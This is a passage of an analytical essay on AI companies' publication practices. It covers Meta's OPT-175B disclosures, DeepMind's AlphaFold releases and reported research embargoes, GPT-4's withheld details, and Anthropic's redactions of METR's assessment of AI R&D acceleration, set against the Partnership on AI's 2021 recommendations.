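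| Downstream consequences | Results of tests for stereotypes and toxic text, with citations to earlier work on wider risks | Partly, since it says little about deliberate misuse |
| Computing power | The number and type of chips, carbon emissions, and a daily logbook of problems | Yes, in more detail than the Partnership asked for |

Meta was unusually open about the computing used to train the model. It used 992 graphics processors, and hardware failures forced the team to restart the run manually at least 35 times over about two months. Meta estimated that training emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with an outside estimate of 500 tons for GPT-3, but said that including test runs and downtime roughly doubled its figure.

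By these numbers, the run would have cost about $2.9 million at $2 per processor-hour, so a company could have afforded to copy the model but a lone spammer could not. Meta's Zhang and colleagues discussed these processor-hour figures only as a help to other researchers and as an environmental impact.

Meta AI's researchers also openly reported the model's faults. OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 did, and it did worse in most categories of a test for stereotypes. The researchers considered the technology premature for commercial use. But these tests measured the model's output, not how a malicious person might use it. The release was new in giving many outside laboratories the weights of a model this large, and under the Partnership's rule of proportionality, that deserved the most discussion. Meta AI said its non-commercial licence was meant to prevent misuse but did not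 specify what kind.

Anyone could download the smaller models, which eventually went up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry had to apply for the largest. Meta therefore cited the white paper in support of openness while restricting access to the most capable model. This restriction was compatible with the Partnership's advice, which also suggests vetted access for risky work, but Meta credited the Partnership only for the disclosures.

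Meta might have disclosed much of this anyway. It presented the release as part of its commitment to open science, and it was copying a two-year-old model, so it had little to keep secret. But the Partnership on AI's *Recommendations in Practice* quotes Susan Zhang, one of the lead researchers, as saying that her team was "fortunate" to have the guidance because a fast-moving field often has no established practices. Although she was speaking on the Partnership's own blog as an employee of a member company, she was in a position to know whether the guidance had helped.

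Y-Lan Boureau of Facebook AI Research gave feedback on the white paper and later advised the OPT team on responsible conduct. The guidance may have reached the team through her as much as through the document.

### DeepMind and AlphaFold

In 2022, DeepMind published an account of how it had decided to release AlphaFold, its system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins. In that account, *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) say that the company had contributed to standards developed by Google, the Partnership and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. They don't mention the white paper, so their account is no evidence that DeepMind followed it.

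The process they describe is still close to the third recommendation. An internal committee of machine-learning researchers, ethicists, security experts and others met every two weeks to review projects, papers and collaborations. For AlphaFold, DeepMind also consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biosecurity and human rights. The company concluded from these discussions that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because so many practical barriers remained.

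The consultation also made the release more open. DeepMind had considered leaving out predictions in which AlphaFold had little confidence, but biologists convinced it to include them with clear labels. The company released the code and eventually more than 200 million predicted structures for free.

DeepMind says it began weighing AlphaFold's risks as it prepared for a scientific contest in 2020, before the white paper existed. Any ideas that passed between the two organisations may have gone from DeepMind to the Partnership, since DeepMind's Iason Gabriel commented on the draft. AlphaFold was also a fairly easy case, with large benefits and little apparent danger. A company is also more likely to blog about a review that led to a popular release than about one that led it to withhold a paper.

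### Companies disclose less

The Partnership asked research leaders to make their review processes public. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) expected that most AI companies had policies on information hazards but kept them private, though this was an impression and not based on a survey. The only published policy they named came from Conjecture, an AI research company. A company can have good reasons to withhold a dangerous result, but it is harder to see the danger in publishing how it decides what to withhold.

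In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, design, training data and the computing power used. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. It had published the size and design of GPT-2 even while withholding the weights. The first recommendation is that authors report the computing power they used, which Meta had done for OPT-175B ten months before GPT-4's release.

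DeepMind's next major release of AlphaFold was much less open too. AlphaFold 3, which *Nature* published in May 2024, also models how proteins interact with small molecules such as drugs. The paper came without the code. Within days, ten scientists had written a protest letter and more than 40 others had signed it. In Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, the complaints are specific:

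- One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal. He asked for the code repeatedly and never got it.
- DeepMind's website limited each user to ten predictions a day, too few to check the paper's broad claims.
- The website could not make predictions for new drug-like molecules, although this ability was one of the paper's central claims.
- The paper outlined the method in pseudocode, an informal description that would take months to turn into working software.

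Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that a company may profit from its inventions. They thought a paper with so little detail belonged on the company's website rather than in a journal, and blamed *Nature* for not enforcing its own rules on code. DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use that November.

The episode suggests that the Partnership's sixth recommendation, which relies on conferences and journals to judge risky work, would be hard to carry out. If a leading journal will publish a famous company's paper without letting a reviewer see the code, a risk panel at a smaller venue is unlikely to see it either.

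In 2025, Google DeepMind reportedly tightened its rules for all research papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises a *Financial Times* report, based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, in 2017.

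Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, or that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

These accounts come from a handful of unnamed people, some of whom had left DeepMind. If the accounts are accurate, by 2025 DeepMind had put in place much of what the Partnership recommended, including internal review before publication and a fixed-length delay, and was using it to protect Google's market position. The white paper describes in some detail how to review research but doesn't define what counts as too risky, so a company can follow the procedure while screening papers for something else, such as commercial harm.

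### Anthropic and the redacted evidence

The most recent case is research on how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent months examining this at Anthropic, which gave it internal data and let it interview staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

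Readers cannot see most of the evidence behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help outsiders judge whether the speed-up can continue.

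METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore knows roughly what is missing. But when a company quietly stops one of its own papers, outsiders learn that it existed only if an employee talks to a journalist.

A committee of the British parliament then asked for the full report. Anthropic's Pip White refused in a December 4 letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She called the redacted information highly commercially sensitive and repeated that it could speed up other developers. She also accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

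The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a copy in confidence by December 11 and argued that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety.

### Caution or commercial secrecy?

In 2021, the Partnership on AI listed the difficulty of telling these two purposes apart among its unsolved problems. People were already criticising technology companies for publishing papers without data or code. In each of the later cases, the same decision could serve both purposes. The table gives plausible reasons of each kind, which are not necessarily the companies' own.

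| Decision | Cautious reason | Commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI leaves out GPT-4's technical details | Fewer people can build a similar model without safeguards | Fewer rivals can build one to sell |
| DeepMind's website refuses new drug-like molecules | Nobody can use it to look for poisons | Nobody can use it to look for profitable drugs |
| DeepMind delays "strategic" papers for six months | Others have time to prepare for misuse | Google has time to use the idea first |
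| Anthropic redacts evidence about its research | Other developers speed up less, which leaves more time for safety work | Other developers speed up less, which keeps Anthropic ahead |

The two reasons in the last row are almost the same. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast would see slowing other developers as a safety measure, and any company also wants to slow its competitors. Even if Anthropic were completely honest about its motives, that would not settle whether the public should accept the redactions.

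Outsiders can still look for clues about whether a company is withholding research for safety reasons. One is whether it restricts work that is embarrassing but harmless. A paper showing that Google's model scores below a rival's would barely help an attacker, so if DeepMind held such papers back, safety is a poor explanation. Another is how the company chooses what to delay. DeepMind reportedly embargoed papers of strategic value, which may or may not be the dangerous ones.

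A third clue is whether the company will show the material privately to a non-competitor. Anthropic did this with METR, which counts in its favour, and Byrne's request is another such test. A refusal would not prove a commercial motive, since a parliamentary committee may be more likely to leak than a small technical organisation. But if Anthropic is worried only about other developers, it should be able to find an arrangement that satisfies the committee.

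The white paper suggested disclosing a company's edits to a paper. This could reveal that a conclusion had been softened, but it would not help when the company blocks publication entirely.

### Why did so few companies follow the recommendations?

In 2020, the year before the recommendations came out, the Partnership on AI's job advertisement *Publication Norms Research Fellow* named coordination problems and a lack of resources as the main obstacles to responsible publication. Other explanations have since become plausible, and the company cases support some much better than others.

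**Competition** is the explanation that best fits the evidence. OpenAI cited it as a reason for withholding details of GPT-4. DeepMind tightened its rules after a period in which, according to a report reposted on Slashdot, investors worried that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take, according to Schuett and colleagues. Competition also helps explain why Meta was the exception. Meta was behind in 2022, so it gave away little by describing how it had caught up with a model from 2020.

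Competition explains mainly why companies stopped disclosing. Praising an employee who spots a danger or holding a seminar on possible harms doesn't help a rival, so competition doesn't explain why a company would fail to do either. Some companies may do these things without saying so publicly.

The lack of enforcement matters too, but mostly because of competition. Meta followed the first recommendation voluntarily because openness suited its plans. When following the recommendations would have meant giving something up, the Partnership could not make companies comply, and its members had not endorsed the white paper. Companies can enforce publication rules when they want to. DeepMind's scientists complained about the company's rules but, according to the press reports, had to obey them.

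**Rewards for fast publication** are a weaker explanation for limited uptake at companies. The Partnership worried in 2021 that researchers under pressure to beat others to a result had too little time to think about its consequences. This is still true of many university researchers, who face conference deadlines. DeepMind, however, reportedly began publishing more slowly, and it did not use the extra time as the Partnership had hoped. Removing the pressure to publish quickly is therefore not enough to make people think about harm.

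The field also had no agreed levels of risk. The Partnership on AI contrasts this with stem cell research, where journals could base their ethical guidelines on the work of an international society of stem cell scientists. AI had no such society, so each company had to decide for itself what was dangerous.

Some companies have since written their own thresholds, usually for models instead of papers, but disputes continue. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A company and an evaluator with access to its private data can thus disagree about a threshold written for one purpose, so a scale for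 all AI research would produce many more disputes. Agreed levels would make decisions more consistent but would still require judgement.

The Partnership's **staff and priorities** probably made some difference. In 2020 it advertised for one fellow, for six to 12 months, to interview researchers, study other fields, run events and build tools. This was a small effort given that the Partnership itself considered the obstacles serious. By 2023 it was publishing guidance on deploying foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. More staff might have produced the database of experts or the risk levels that the white paper left for later, but they would probably not have persuaded OpenAI to publish GPT-4's size.

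The Partnership's change of subject followed the industry's shift from papers to products. The white paper acknowledges that AI often has no clear line between publishing research and launching a product, and it leaves products for future work. That was a reasonable way to keep the project manageable in 2021. Since then, many of the most important decisions have been about releasing and using models, so a company can follow all six recommendations on its papers and still make its riskiest choices in areas they don't cover. For example, AlphaFold 3 reached most scientists as a website with a daily limit, and the argument over METR's assessment concerns models that Anthropic was using internally.

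This factor and competition reinforce each other. Once a research result is also the core of a product, a detailed paper about it directly helps competitors, and some of the people deciding whether to publish it will have the job of selling the product.

### Influence without citation

Counting citations may underestimate the white paper's influence. Norms often spread through people, and any of the company employees who commented on the draft could have used an idea from it at work without citing it. Boureau may have brought ideas from it to Meta, and a citation count would have missed this if Zhang's team had not cited the white paper. It would also miss a private review policy based on the recommendations. The cases here come from companies that chose to describe what they did, or whose employees complained, so they are not a systematic count of adoption.

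Some current practice resembles the Partnership's advice. DeepMind reviewed AlphaFold with outside experts, and developers now routinely restrict who can use a risky model. But this is weak evidence that the Partnership influenced them, because most of these ideas were circulating before May 2021. OpenAI had already released GPT-2 in stages, and DeepMind's committee was apparently working on AlphaFold while the Partnership was still holding workshops.

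Better evidence of the recommendations' influence would be a practice that companies adopted after 2021 and that few people had recommended before. Reporting computing power so that others can judge who could copy a model was a fairly new recommendation, since researchers had mostly discussed computing power in terms of cost, reproducibility and the environment. Meta reported the figure without saying who could copy its model, and OpenAI stopped reporting it.
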